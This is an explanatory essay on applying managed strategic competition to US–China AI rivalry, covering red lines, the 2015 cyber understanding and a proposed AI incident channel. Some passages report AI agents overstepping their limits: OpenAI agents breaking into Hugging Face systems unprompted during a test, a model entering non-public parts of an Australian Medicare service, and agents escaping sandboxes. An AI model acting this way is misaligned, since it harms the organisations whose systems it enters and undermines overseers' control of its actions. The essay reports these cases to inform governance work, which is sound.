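# Managed strategic competition as a framework for US–China AI rivalry

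## What managed strategic competition means and how it came to be applied to AI

Managed strategic competition is a proposal for relations between the United States and China. Its proponents expect the rivalry to last a long time and do not try to end it. They want both governments to agree on how to handle the acts each would treat as intolerable, keep communication channels open for crises, and cooperate on a few subjects where both stand to lose, while competing on everything else. Kevin Rudd, a former prime minister of Australia, gave the idea its name and structure in 2021. He was mainly worried about a war over Taiwan. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Joe Biden from 2021 to 2025, has since argued that the approach, which he calls "managed competition", can also work for artificial intelligence.

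### Rudd's framework

For decades the United States followed a policy of engagement, on the theory that trade and contact would make China a supporter of the existing international order. In *Address to Glasgow University*, Rudd (2024) traced the end of that policy to Xi Jinping's more assertive course after 2014, to which both American parties responded with a doctrine of strategic competition. In *Rivals Within Reason*, Rudd (2022) contrasted managed competition, which has guardrails, with unmanaged competition, in which the two militaries push and shove and everyone hopes that nobody pushes too far on a given day. Rudd set the modest goal of stabilization rather than normalization, which would mean returning to the broad political and economic engagement that Rudd considered gone for good.

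Rudd introduced managed strategic competition in *Short of War*, a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. He proposed hard limits on each country's security policy and conduct, open competition in diplomacy, economics and ideology, and cooperation in certain areas. The precedent was the procedures that Washington and Moscow built after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Rudd hoped that Washington and Beijing could build similar ones without first coming close to disaster.

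Rudd's 2022 book *The Avoidable War* turned this into three tasks for a joint framework. As Rudd, in *China and the U.S.*, an excerpt from the book, sets them out, the two governments would:

- agree on principles and procedures for each other's red lines (acts that a side has said it will treat as intolerable), above all over Taiwan, where an inadvertent crossing could lead to military escalation;
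- identify the fields of nonlethal policy where both accept full-blown competition as normal, including foreign policy, economic policy, ideology and technology, with semiconductors as the example;
- define the areas where they go on cooperating, with climate change as the example. Such an area is a cooperative carve-out.

The conditions Rudd attached matter as much as the list. The negotiators must answer to their presidents for the whole relationship, because someone in charge of only one subject cannot trade it off against another. Rudd had in mind the national security adviser for the United States and, for China, the head of the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, or both. The same people would then manage whatever arrangements they had agreed on.

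Deterrence backs the agreement. In the Glasgow address, Rudd distinguished war by design from war by accident. Deterrence lowers the risk of a deliberate war by making the expected losses from an attack on Taiwan or a US ally too great for Beijing to consider one, while military hotlines and similar measures lower the risk of an accidental war. Rudd told the Australian broadcaster ABC (2026) that deterrence combines military capabilities with Beijing's estimate of American political will.

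Managed strategic competition does not depend on trust. In an interview for Axios' *Former Australian PM Kevin Rudd on U.S.-China "managed competition"* (2022), Rudd asked only for a "deeply realist" understanding of the minimal rules of the road. Each government would use its own means to verify that the other was keeping the agreement. If one side appeared to have crossed a red line, for instance with a cyberattack, the matter would go to the principals on both sides for clarification before anyone escalated.

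Rudd argued that managed strategic competition would reduce accidents and create a pause before escalation when they happen. He acknowledged that it would not stop a premeditated covert attack or either country's pursuit of long-term primacy, and it rests on the assumption that neither side would gain from launching such an attack in the foreseeable future. China has never formally accepted the framework, but Rudd thought in 2024 that the two governments had been practising it tacitly since Biden and Xi met in San Francisco in 2023. Xi has his own formula, "constructive strategic stability", which *From American Primacy to Negotiated Bipolarity* (Arun, 2026) analyses phrase by phrase.

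### Why AI does not stay in one field

Rudd's framework included AI from early on, but only as an area of competition. In *Short of War*, he mentioned it as one of the technologies China planned to dominate by 2035. In Glasgow, he described AI as the most crucial of the contested technologies and placed technology as a whole under "no-holds-barred, but non-violent, competition". His areas for cooperation were financial stability, pandemics and climate.

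To see why that placement is hard to keep, a few terms are necessary. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Companies train such models on very large numbers of advanced chips, so Washington has relied on export controls, which are government limits on selling or giving certain goods or technology to buyers abroad. Sullivan described their scope in an interview with The Wire China: they cover high-end tools for making semiconductors and the processors that frontier training needs, while many lesser chips for games and electronics stay on sale. Other routes to AI ability run around the chips, at least in part. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and its developer cannot call the copies back. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities at lower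 cost. (US government texts since September 2026 use "Super Intelligence", or SI, as the official name for all AI. Chinese texts say "AI".)

A single frontier model can fall into all three of Rudd's fields at once. Its developer sells it around the world, which is ordinary competition. A government might use it for the kind of cyberattack that Rudd gave as an example of crossing a red line. A terrorist group with a copy could threaten both countries, which makes that danger a candidate for cooperation. Sullivan (2026) points out in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that nuclear technology has a fairly clear line between peaceful power and weapons, which international inspectors have long experience of policing. An AI model that speeds up scientific research, however, may also help someone kill people.

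So the two governments cannot put all of AI on one list. They would have to sort particular acts and uses, putting an AI-run attack on a power grid on a different list from the sale of office software. Even then, a move in one field affects the others. A chip control is a legitimate competitive act under Rudd's rules, but it also limits what China's military can build, and Beijing may well respond to it as a security threat. This invites linkage, in which a government makes cooperation on one subject depend on concessions or conduct on another.

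Safety talks can also serve competitive aims. At an Asia Society event in May 2026, Rudd said that China had tended to want bilateral governance mechanisms when it was behind, partly because they let it observe American capabilities and partly because they might constrain those capabilities (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2026). An American official who accepts that reading has a reason to be wary of the talks the framework calls for.

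Climate cooperation was never entirely free of rivalry either. Sullivan told The Wire China that the batteries, motors and power electronics in electric vehicles are also used in drones and robots. But a government can cut and report its emissions without giving up or revealing a weapon. It is much less clear that it can limit and report on its most advanced AI without doing so. Climate also has no real equivalent of a capability shift, a change in what AI systems can do, or in who leads, large enough to alter what each side gains by keeping or breaking an agreement.

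### Sullivan's version

Sullivan came to managed competition as an official responsible for China policy. He told The Wire China that the Biden team started from the premises that China was determined to overtake the United States as the leading power, and that the two countries would have to live alongside each other however that contest went. Its policy was therefore to accept friction and match intense competition with intense diplomacy.

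In mid-2025 the podcast host Nathan Labenz asked whether the United States and China could reach any stable equilibrium once AI became very powerful. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, Sullivan answered with a version of managed competition. In his view, neither side should expect an end state in which it wins and the other loses. They "compete like hell", with enough guardrails to keep the competition from turning into conflict. His fixed aims were to stay ahead at the frontier, to keep any other country from getting so far ahead that the United States is helpless, and to keep communication open to guard against miscalculation. For AI, that last aim suggests an incident channel, a standing line through which one government can quickly warn or question the other about a serious AI event.

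In the 2026 essay, Sullivan lists the risks that give the United States and China reason to talk: terrorists using AI for cyberattacks or new bioweapons, military systems that escalate a crisis by mistake, a market crash set off by automated trading, and, in the longer term, misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their makers did not intend. Scholars, companies and former officials already discuss these risks in Track 2 talks. Sullivan values these talks but insists on official (Track 1) dialogue as well, which by then had produced one meeting in Geneva and a joint statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

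Sullivan also explains why nuclear arms control is only a partial guide. AI blurs the line between civilian and military use, and algorithms are harder to count than warheads. The dangers come from non-state groups and misaligned systems as well as rival states. In the United States, competing private companies drive the technology. Nobody knows how far or how fast AI will advance, whereas nuclear negotiators largely understood the technology they were negotiating over.

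Several of these differences affect Rudd's conditions. He counted on verification systems that each country had already deployed, but those suit missiles and ships far better than software. He also counted on a senior official who could speak for the whole relationship. A national security adviser can coordinate government departments but may not be able to make commitments for half a dozen rival AI companies.

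A larger difference between the two versions is easy to miss because they have nearly the same name. Rudd wants a joint framework, which he says neither side can build alone. Much of what Sullivan describes is a strategy that Washington can follow on its own, alongside steady diplomacy. Because this strategy needs Beijing to talk but not to accept a shared theory of the relationship, it is easier to start and probably easier to abandon.

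Labenz pressed Sullivan on the weak point, asking whether both sides must first renounce strategic dominance if each suspects the other of seeking it and a data center is harder to inspect than a missile silo. Sullivan admitted that his answer would sound evasive. He said that some ambiguity is manageable for now, and better than explicit declarations while nobody knows what the technology will become. This is sensible enough as diplomacy, but it does not answer the objection. In the same conversation, Sullivan said he wanted the United States to win the race to the most powerful AI, and Chinese planners have no obvious reason to believe that the winner would settle for a comfortable lead.

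As evidence that the approach works, Sullivan cites the second half of the Biden administration, when Washington tightened chip controls and still had working channels between leaders, militaries and senior advisers. He is judging a policy he designed, based on roughly two years of practice. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Labenz offers a friendly criticism. He thinks managed competition may be the best path available, but he finds little in the standard diplomatic toolkit for the most extreme AI scenarios, where good leadership might matter most.

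### What Rudd has said about AI in 2026

Rudd spoke about AI repeatedly in 2026, often as an analyst of Beijing's thinking. On a January panel transcribed in Geopolitechs' *Graham Allison at Davos*, he named tariffs, technology and Taiwan as the core issues for any managed relationship, but did not claim to know what was possible on them. Country News' *Former PM warns of China leapfrogging the US with AI* reports a speech in which he said that China sees AI as a way to leapfrog the West, while democracies are also debating its dangers, such as AI agents "escaping from the sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain them.

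Rudd's remarks closest to the framework came in May, just before President Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing. Rudd said that Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, had terrified governments because it might fall into the wrong hands. Rudd rejected the idea that only democracies had reason to fear such models, and saw a possible "small opening" for a genuine dialogue between experts on both sides, according to The Singju Post. Such a dialogue would move at least one kind of AI risk from Rudd's competitive area toward the cooperative one. But Rudd offered it as an open question, and added that such hopes had collapsed at the last minute before. In September, Rudd (2026) discussed AI in *Australia-US Relations under the Trump Administration* in terms of American investment in Australia, and did not address rules between Washington and Beijing.

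### How it differs from a decisive lead, a grand bargain and a halt

Managed competition allows a country to pursue a lead in AI but assumes that its rival will still be there afterwards, and Sullivan explicitly rejects regime change in China as a goal. A government will seek a decisive lead, one large enough to settle the rivalry, if it takes literally Trump's July 2026 remark about AI that "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period," quoted in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). A grand bargain would settle the rivalry by agreement, but Sullivan doubts that any such deal could work because both countries would go on competing after they signed it. He sees the competition as a "chronic condition" to manage. Managed competition also doesn't require a binding halt, under which both sides would stop developing the most capable systems or cap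 what they can do. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) presents the American case that Washington can have a security interest in AI safety without trusting China, sharing frontier models or slowing down.

In practice, managed strategic competition is hardest to distinguish from the pursuit of a decisive lead. In September 2022 Sullivan said that the United States must keep "as large a lead as possible" in certain foundational technologies, and a month later he described the policy as a "small yard" of restricted technologies behind a "high fence". Sullivan sees no contradiction, since the lead was to come from a few high-end chips and tools while most trade continued. Readers in Beijing might understandably pay more attention to the goal of a large lead than to the narrow scope of the restrictions. The Trump administration has similarly competing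 aims. In an interview with Mitchell (2026, *Hegseth*) after the Beijing summit, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wanted both guardrails on AI and an American advantage in it, and acknowledged the tension between them.

As of December 2026, the two governments are competing while also talking. In September, CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) described a contest over models, chips and supply chains while the two sides explored ways to manage the risks. Lowy Institute's *US-China* warned in November that another Trump–Xi meeting should not distract from their fierce competition. Rudd told a Beijing audience the same month that the current stability is only tactical, according to Caixin's *澳前总理陆克文：中美当前仍是战术性的稳定状态* (2026).

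## How red lines for AI would be drawn, and which have been proposed

Rudd put red lines first among the tasks of a joint framework. A red line can be a warning that one government issues alone or a rule that two governments agree to keep. Either way, the other side has to know what to avoid and have a reason to avoid it.

### What makes a red line work

A working red line needs four things:

- A defined act. Both governments should be able to look at the same event and usually agree on whether it crosses the line. "Do not misuse AI" fails this test, while "do not shut down the other country's hospitals" comes much closer.
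- A way to detect the act, preferably before it does much damage.
- A way to attribute it. The injured government needs to know who was responsible, and whether the other government ordered the act, tolerated it or knew nothing about it.
- A known consequence. The other side must have a fair idea beforehand of what it would lose, and must believe the threat.

Governments do not always want a precise definition. When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, Xi named four Chinese red lines, according to the Chinese account of the meeting in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and China's right to development. Because these are subjects rather than specific actions, an American official could not tell from them whether another round of chip controls, which Xi criticized at the same meeting, would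 cross the fourth line. Vagueness may deter a wider range of conduct, but it also makes accidental crossings more likely, and Rudd most wanted to prevent those.

Rudd relies on each country to detect violations with its own surveillance systems, and on deterrence for the consequence. His own contribution is a pause between detection and consequence.

### Rudd's procedure for a breach

Under this procedure, an apparent breach goes straight to the principals for clarification. Rudd thought this would help most with accidents at sea, in the air or in cyberspace. He did not specify how long the pause for clarification should last or what would count as a satisfactory answer, and he acknowledged that the details and enforcement would be difficult.

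After a collision between two ships, each navy can usually find out fairly quickly what its own crew did, but the owners of an AI system may be much less certain what their system did. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* includes a typology of AI-powered military crises that distinguishes intentional disruption from accidental or unauthorized disruption, and covers errors that nobody can identify inside a model. A senior official answering the other side's question in good faith might therefore have to say that nobody knows yet what happened.

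Something like this happened on a small scale in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, stressed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which were unrelated to their task. If the target had been a hospital in Shanghai, Washington could have said truthfully that no American had ordered the attack, and Rudd's pause would have given Beijing time to consider that answer. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, warns in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that distrustful governments may have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from an attack.

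The procedure is much less useful against a deliberate covert operation, because a government that ordered one will probably deny it and the principals will learn very little.

### The line both presidents have stated

Only one AI red line has the public support of both countries' leaders. When they met in Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese foreign ministry published the same phrase, but with "stressed" instead of "affirmed". Neither sentence mentions AI, though both directly follow passages about it. The White House added that the leaders wanted both countries to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but the Chinese ministry left that out.

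Even this agreement took more than a year to negotiate. According to Sullivan, Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a bilateral deal would put some distance between Beijing and Moscow. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan said the two sides did not have this agreement when the presidents met at Woodside, California, a year earlier. Asked what had changed since China's recent refusal to join a similar declaration from a conference in Seoul, he said he could not speak for Beijing's decision-making. He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, but he saw a long-term risk that two nuclear powers with significant AI capability might reach no common understanding on either subject.

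Sullivan called the result an agreement. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, see it as two parallel declarations. In their view, each government kept humans in control for its own reasons and did not make its restraint depend on the other's. The diplomats negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but not whether to follow it. Their reading fits the text better, because each president recognized a need, but neither promised the other anything or said what would follow if the other fell short.

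The statement barely meets any of the four requirements. Its definition is incomplete, since a commander who has three minutes to approve a machine's recommendation is formally in control but hardly so in practice. It does not address AI in early-warning systems, which could shape the decision long before a human makes it. Neither government can readily inspect the other's nuclear command software, so violations would be very hard to detect, and the statement sets no consequence for them.

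But the same features may help it last. Neither country appears to want to automate a nuclear launch, so both give up little by holding back. Neither made its restraint conditional, so a dispute over trade or Taiwan need not end it. Some Chinese scholars would like to go further. In May 2026, for example, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed AI-related red lines in nuclear command as one of the high-risk subjects suitable for talks, according to expert views collected by aisafetychina.

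### The prohibitions others have proposed

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The industry analyst Paul Triolo hopes it can establish a crisis management mechanism with red lines. His list, as quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, covers AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft, and use by third parties and non-state actors.

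These proposals are still broad categories, and negotiators would have to name the specific act that each one prohibits. A ban on model theft, for example, would have to address distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Breaking into a company's servers to copy a model is theft by almost any definition, but distilling it from answers that the company sells is much harder to classify. Xiao describes a dispute that followed the Chinese company Moonshot AI's release of its Kimi K3 model in 2026. Debate escalated in Washington over whether Chinese firms had distilled American models, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent floated sanctions, and China's commerce ministry complained of double standards. Until the two governments agree on what counts as theft, a red line against it would probably lead to more accusations than restraint.

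US and Chinese interests are closer on military escalation. The think tank CNAS (2026) considers military AI the most tractable subject for talks, since both governments want to avoid unintended escalation. In China Daily (2026), a Chinese expert named Teng proposed that humans must remain responsible for life-and-death decisions. That principle sounds like the nuclear statement but would require militaries to give up far more. They use AI in drones and missile defense partly because it reacts faster than people do, and a strict rule would take away some of that advantage.

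A red line on non-state use would not bind terrorist groups, because they are not parties to the agreement. The two governments could only promise to obstruct such groups and perhaps warn each other about them.

Xiao makes a narrower proposal, that the two governments identify protected categories of critical infrastructure and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Protected categories define a red line by what is attacked, and negative lists by the kind of activity. Negotiators could combine them, for instance by ruling out self-spreading attack software against any target and disruptive attacks of any kind on hospitals.

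In September 2026, Dario Amodei asked the UN Security Council to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), he wanted to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, then create systems for governments to verify each other's commitments, and finally set up a global alert system.

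Almost every government has already agreed not to make biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits developing, producing or stockpiling them by any method, and The Washington Times (2025) counts 189 member states. For those states, a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would add little. It could add more if it required them to make AI companies block users who seek help with such weapons.

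The convention's weakness has always been detection, and AI does not obviously fix that. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), James Lewis recalls that negotiators once considered restrictions on breweries, because brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons. He cites an American strike on a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in the 1990s, after satellite images and soil samples had wrongly suggested weapons production. Lewis thinks calls for an AI bioweapons agreement are disconnected from reality. He doubts that AI changes much, partly because biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, since they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. But this also suggests that the two governments would give up little by renouncing these weapons.

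Intent is even harder to judge than equipment. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton discusses a September 2026 report in which Anthropic documented misuse of its models that could support bioweapons development. The company had tried to judge users' intentions from technical details, such as whether they were working with potential pandemic pathogens, and from signs such as the credibility of their institutions. In one case its model, Claude, supplied information because the user's research focused on attenuation, or weakening a pathogen. If this is difficult for a company that can read the conversation, it will be harder for a foreign government. Paxton adds that rivalry distorts such judgments, because leaders tend to assume the worst and suspicion in one area spreads to others.

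Some Americans believe China is already breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Andrew Weber, a former senior Pentagon official, told The New York Times (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*) that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. If he is right, a second promise would not help much without a way to check it. In September 2025 Trump announced that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, saw this as an unexpected political opening.

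The administration was less receptive a year later. At the Security Council meeting that Amodei addressed, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected any "new global governance structure" to constrain AI, as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*. Roytburg reports that the next day, before meeting Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave "super intelligence" exactly where it was and that China's position was the same.

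### A worked example: power grids and hospitals

The most natural of the proposed red lines is probably an agreement that neither government will carry out an AI-enabled attack on the other's power grid or hospitals. This example shows how much work it takes to meet each requirement.

The words "AI-enabled" make the definition hard to apply. Skilled hackers can use AI at many stages of an operation, so investigators would have to establish which parts a model had carried out, and the attacker could dispute each finding. It would be simpler to drop the words and prohibit causing a loss of electricity or medical care by any cyber means. AI would still be the reason for the rule, but nobody would need to prove its role in an attack.

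The word "attack" is harder to define. A spy mapping a power company's control network may need the same access as a saboteur preparing to cut the power, and neither government is likely to give up spying. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes reports that Anthropic had placed engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive AI cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. A government doing such work will want a narrow rule. It may also refuse to rule out attacks on a grid that supplies enemy bases in wartime, so the realistic version is a peacetime ban on causing outages.

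The narrow rule is easier to monitor, but it applies only once the harm has begun. A blackout is obvious, and so is a hospital that cannot open its patient records, although investigators still have to rule out ordinary equipment failure. Access that an intruder has planted but not yet used is much harder to find.

AI makes the most difference to attribution. Because open-weight models are freely available, finding that a Chinese one was used in an attack on an American hospital would not show that Beijing was involved. The attacker might be a criminal gang, or an AI agent that nobody told to attack. A workable rule would therefore require each government to promise not to conduct or knowingly support such attacks, and to help stop attacks coming from its territory, whoever began them.

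The consequence should depend on which part of the rule a government has broken. An accident that it reports and helps to contain might lead only to a demand for compensation. A deliberate attack would require a much harsher response, but a threat to retaliate in kind would endanger the other country's patients, whom the rule is meant to protect. Sanctions or operations against military networks would be better responses. Each government would need to decide its response beforehand and communicate at least the outline.

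### How a cyber line has fared since 2015

Washington and Beijing have already tried a rule with a similar structure. On September 25, 2015, President Barack Obama announced a "common understanding" with Xi that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage (Obama administration, 2015). A few days earlier, an article in Fortune (2015) had predicted a different deal, which would cover cyber warfare but leave out commercial theft.

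The two governments defined the prohibited theft largely by its purpose. In the text quoted by Conventus Law (2015), the theft must have "the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Stealing the same file for military intelligence would not break the rule, so an investigator had to work out why the thief took it.

They also agreed to respond promptly to requests for help, cooperate in reducing malicious activity from their territory, and provide updates on the results of investigations, according to the terms reproduced in Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*. A high-level dialogue would meet twice a year to review the timeliness and quality of the responses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. Like Rudd's procedure, this sent complaints to senior officials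 on both sides. The understanding set no penalty for a breach. The pressure came instead from the sanctions that Washington had made clear it was considering.

In the best-known attempt to measure the results, the security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that intrusions by 72 groups it suspected of operating from China had fallen sharply. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding, and FireEye also credited public exposure of Chinese hacking and Xi's reorganization of the military. Nor can one company's count fully distinguish fewer intrusions from stealthier ones. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals over a long hacking campaign against technology companies and said that the conduct violated China's 2015 commitment. The understanding may well have reinforced a real decline for a while, but it is hard to credit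 it with more.

Infrastructure received much weaker protection in 2015. According to Rennack and Theohary's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, Obama and Xi's governments agreed to promote norms for state conduct in cyberspace. The two governments also referred to a UN report from that July, which experts from both countries had helped write. The report includes a voluntary norm against intentionally damaging another state's critical infrastructure.

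In February 2024, American security agencies warned that a Chinese state-sponsored group known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of US communications, energy, transport and water organizations. The group had kept access to some of them for at least five years, largely by using tools already on the systems, which made it hard to detect. The agencies judged that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or conflict.

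Volt Typhoon did not break the 2015 rule on theft, because it was not stealing trade secrets for Chinese companies. It would not clearly break a rule against attacks on the grid either, since preparing an outage is different from causing one. Negotiators could extend that rule to cover planting access in grid networks, but this is hard to detect and looks a lot like ordinary espionage.

The episode is also a rough test of Rudd's procedure. At Lima, Biden raised Chinese cyberattacks on civilian critical infrastructure directly with Xi. According to the Chinese account, Xi's position was that no evidence supported such claims and that China was itself a victim of cyberattacks. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Chinese officials made indirect remarks at a meeting in Geneva that December, and that the Americans present took them as an admission and a warning over Taiwan. If the Americans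 were right, the talks did clarify something, though what they learned was closer to a threat than a reassurance.

### Whether red lines must wait for trust

MacCarthy and Schonander think Triolo's list is too ambitious for the next phase of talks. They would limit the dialogue to technical experts exchanging methods for testing models and reducing risks. Red lines might follow once gradual confidence-building had restored a minimum level of trust.

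The 2015 understanding counts against a strict version of this view. Only days before announcing it, Obama had called Chinese commercial hacking an act of aggression, yet the two governments still agreed on a definition and a procedure. Rudd expects his framework to rely on verification alone. Lewis attributes the Cold War agreements to a shared fear of nuclear war, which the Cuban missile crisis had made vivid. MacCarthy's own earlier article, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, offers another counterexample by describing how Washington and Moscow worked together on satellite monitoring, on-site inspection and exchanges of missile data to support arms control while they were still adversaries.

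Those two governments, however, could count missiles to check compliance. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that outsiders cannot tell whether an AI program complies with an agreement, so a government that keeps its word is constrained while one that cheats gains an advantage. Xiao also thinks that official talks need some mutual trust to make progress, and suggests that the US and China avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before they meet.

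The trust a red line needs therefore depends mainly on how easily each side can detect a breach and how much it could gain from committing one. MacCarthy and Schonander have a strong case on planted network access and secret laboratories, at least until the two countries have better ways to check compliance. Their case is much weaker on a peacetime blackout or the shutdown of a hospital, which the victim would notice at once. Amodei's sequence puts a bioweapons ban first and verification later, so it begins with one of the hardest acts to detect. A rule against causing outages would be easier to start with, although it would leave intrusions like Volt Typhoon's in place.

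## How an AI incident channel would work

Under Rudd's procedure for an apparent breach, one government first asks the other what happened, so each side needs someone who can ask quickly and someone who can answer. In September 2026, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a line for AI incidents, which each country's summit statement mentioned in one sentence.

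### What the two governments agreed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The proposal left out chip export controls, and Beijing had not said by the next day whether it accepted. The two sides reached a deal before the week was over, and that speed may explain why the deal contains so little.

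The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on September 25, and the Chinese State Council published its own text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes both texts, which match almost word for word. Washington agreed to a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and Beijing to the same channel for "AI incidents". Both also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one.

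The difference between the terms "SI" and "AI" is probably harmless for now. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use it. Since the Trump administration applies the term to all AI, the two texts should cover the same systems. However, a duty officer could read "super intelligence" in its older sense, as a machine far more capable than people, and decide that a break-in by an ordinary coding agent does not qualify. A one-line definition would prevent that misreading.

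A larger gap is how the AI channel would apply to the armed forces. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the channel among the eight outcomes and separately reports that the two militaries will sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. It is not clear which line an officer should use if one country's AI-guided drone strayed into the other's airspace.

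Bessent gave the fullest public account of the channel in a speech on November 10. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that either nation would be able to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. If "its models" means the sender's own, Bessent was describing a line for self-reporting, but Rudd's procedure also requires a line for questioning the other side. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, so it was still a plan in November.

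A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents either side should report, or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports what Bessent told CNBC afterwards about human involvement in military decisions, but does not mention the channel.

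### From the laboratory to the message

The first step is noticing the incident, and when a model is under test, the company's own engineers will usually do that. OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. A developer in this position has logs of what its agent did, which are better evidence than the victim is likely to have.

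However, the government may hear about an incident late. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main American body for testing frontier models, has only voluntary arrangements with the leading companies, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but to a state office and normally within 15 days, which is too slow when a foreign government has to respond the same day. The problem is worse with open-weight models, because the developer cannot see what other people's copies are doing.

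Once officials know about an incident, someone has to decide whether to tell the other country. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" between the companies, universities and specialist safety groups that have much of the best knowledge about frontier AI risks and the governments that have the authority to manage a national crisis. Asia Society uses the same phrase for a gap inside each government. In the United States, CAISI can evaluate a model but cannot regulate anyone. The National Security Agency has far more influence within the government, but it also conducts offensive cyber operations, which makes it an awkward partner for early talks with Beijing. Bessent leads the AI talks because they grew out of trade negotiations, and his small staff would have to coordinate all the other agencies. In China, the internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the military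 all have a stake, and none is clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models.

An alert would have to pass from a company to an agency that understands it, and then to an official who can approve sending it. People at each stage have reasons to wait or stay silent, especially if China might never find out. The company may fear lawsuits and bad publicity, an intelligence agency may not want to reveal what it was testing, and a political appointee may not want to admit an American failure to Beijing.

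A clear threshold would make it harder for officials to delay an alert. Xiao proposes that the channel cover major safety incidents, unexpected behavior by frontier models, significant AI-enabled cyber events, large failures affecting critical infrastructure, and newly found AI vulnerabilities. These are useful subjects for the channel, but the list is too broad as a trigger for alerts because models routinely behave unexpectedly in testing. A narrower rule might require an alert whenever an AI system has acted without permission on a network in the other country, or when its developer has lost control of it and cannot rule out that it has done so. Officials could apply that rule without first agreeing on how dangerous the model is.

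The message itself has a good precedent. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in 1986, within months of the Chernobyl disaster, and both the United States and China belong to it. A state must report at once an accident that may spread radiation across borders, giving its nature, time and location. (The convention leaves accidents with nuclear weapons to each state's discretion, and an AI channel might well end up with a similar exception for military systems.) A minimal AI alert would cover:

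- when the incident began and whether the system is still active;
- which networks it has reached, including any that the other side may not have found yet;
- whether anyone in the company or the government authorized the action;
- what the sender has done to stop it, and what the recipient can do, such as blocking certain addresses or cancelling stolen passwords;
- what the sender does not yet know;
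- a technical contact, and the time of the next update.

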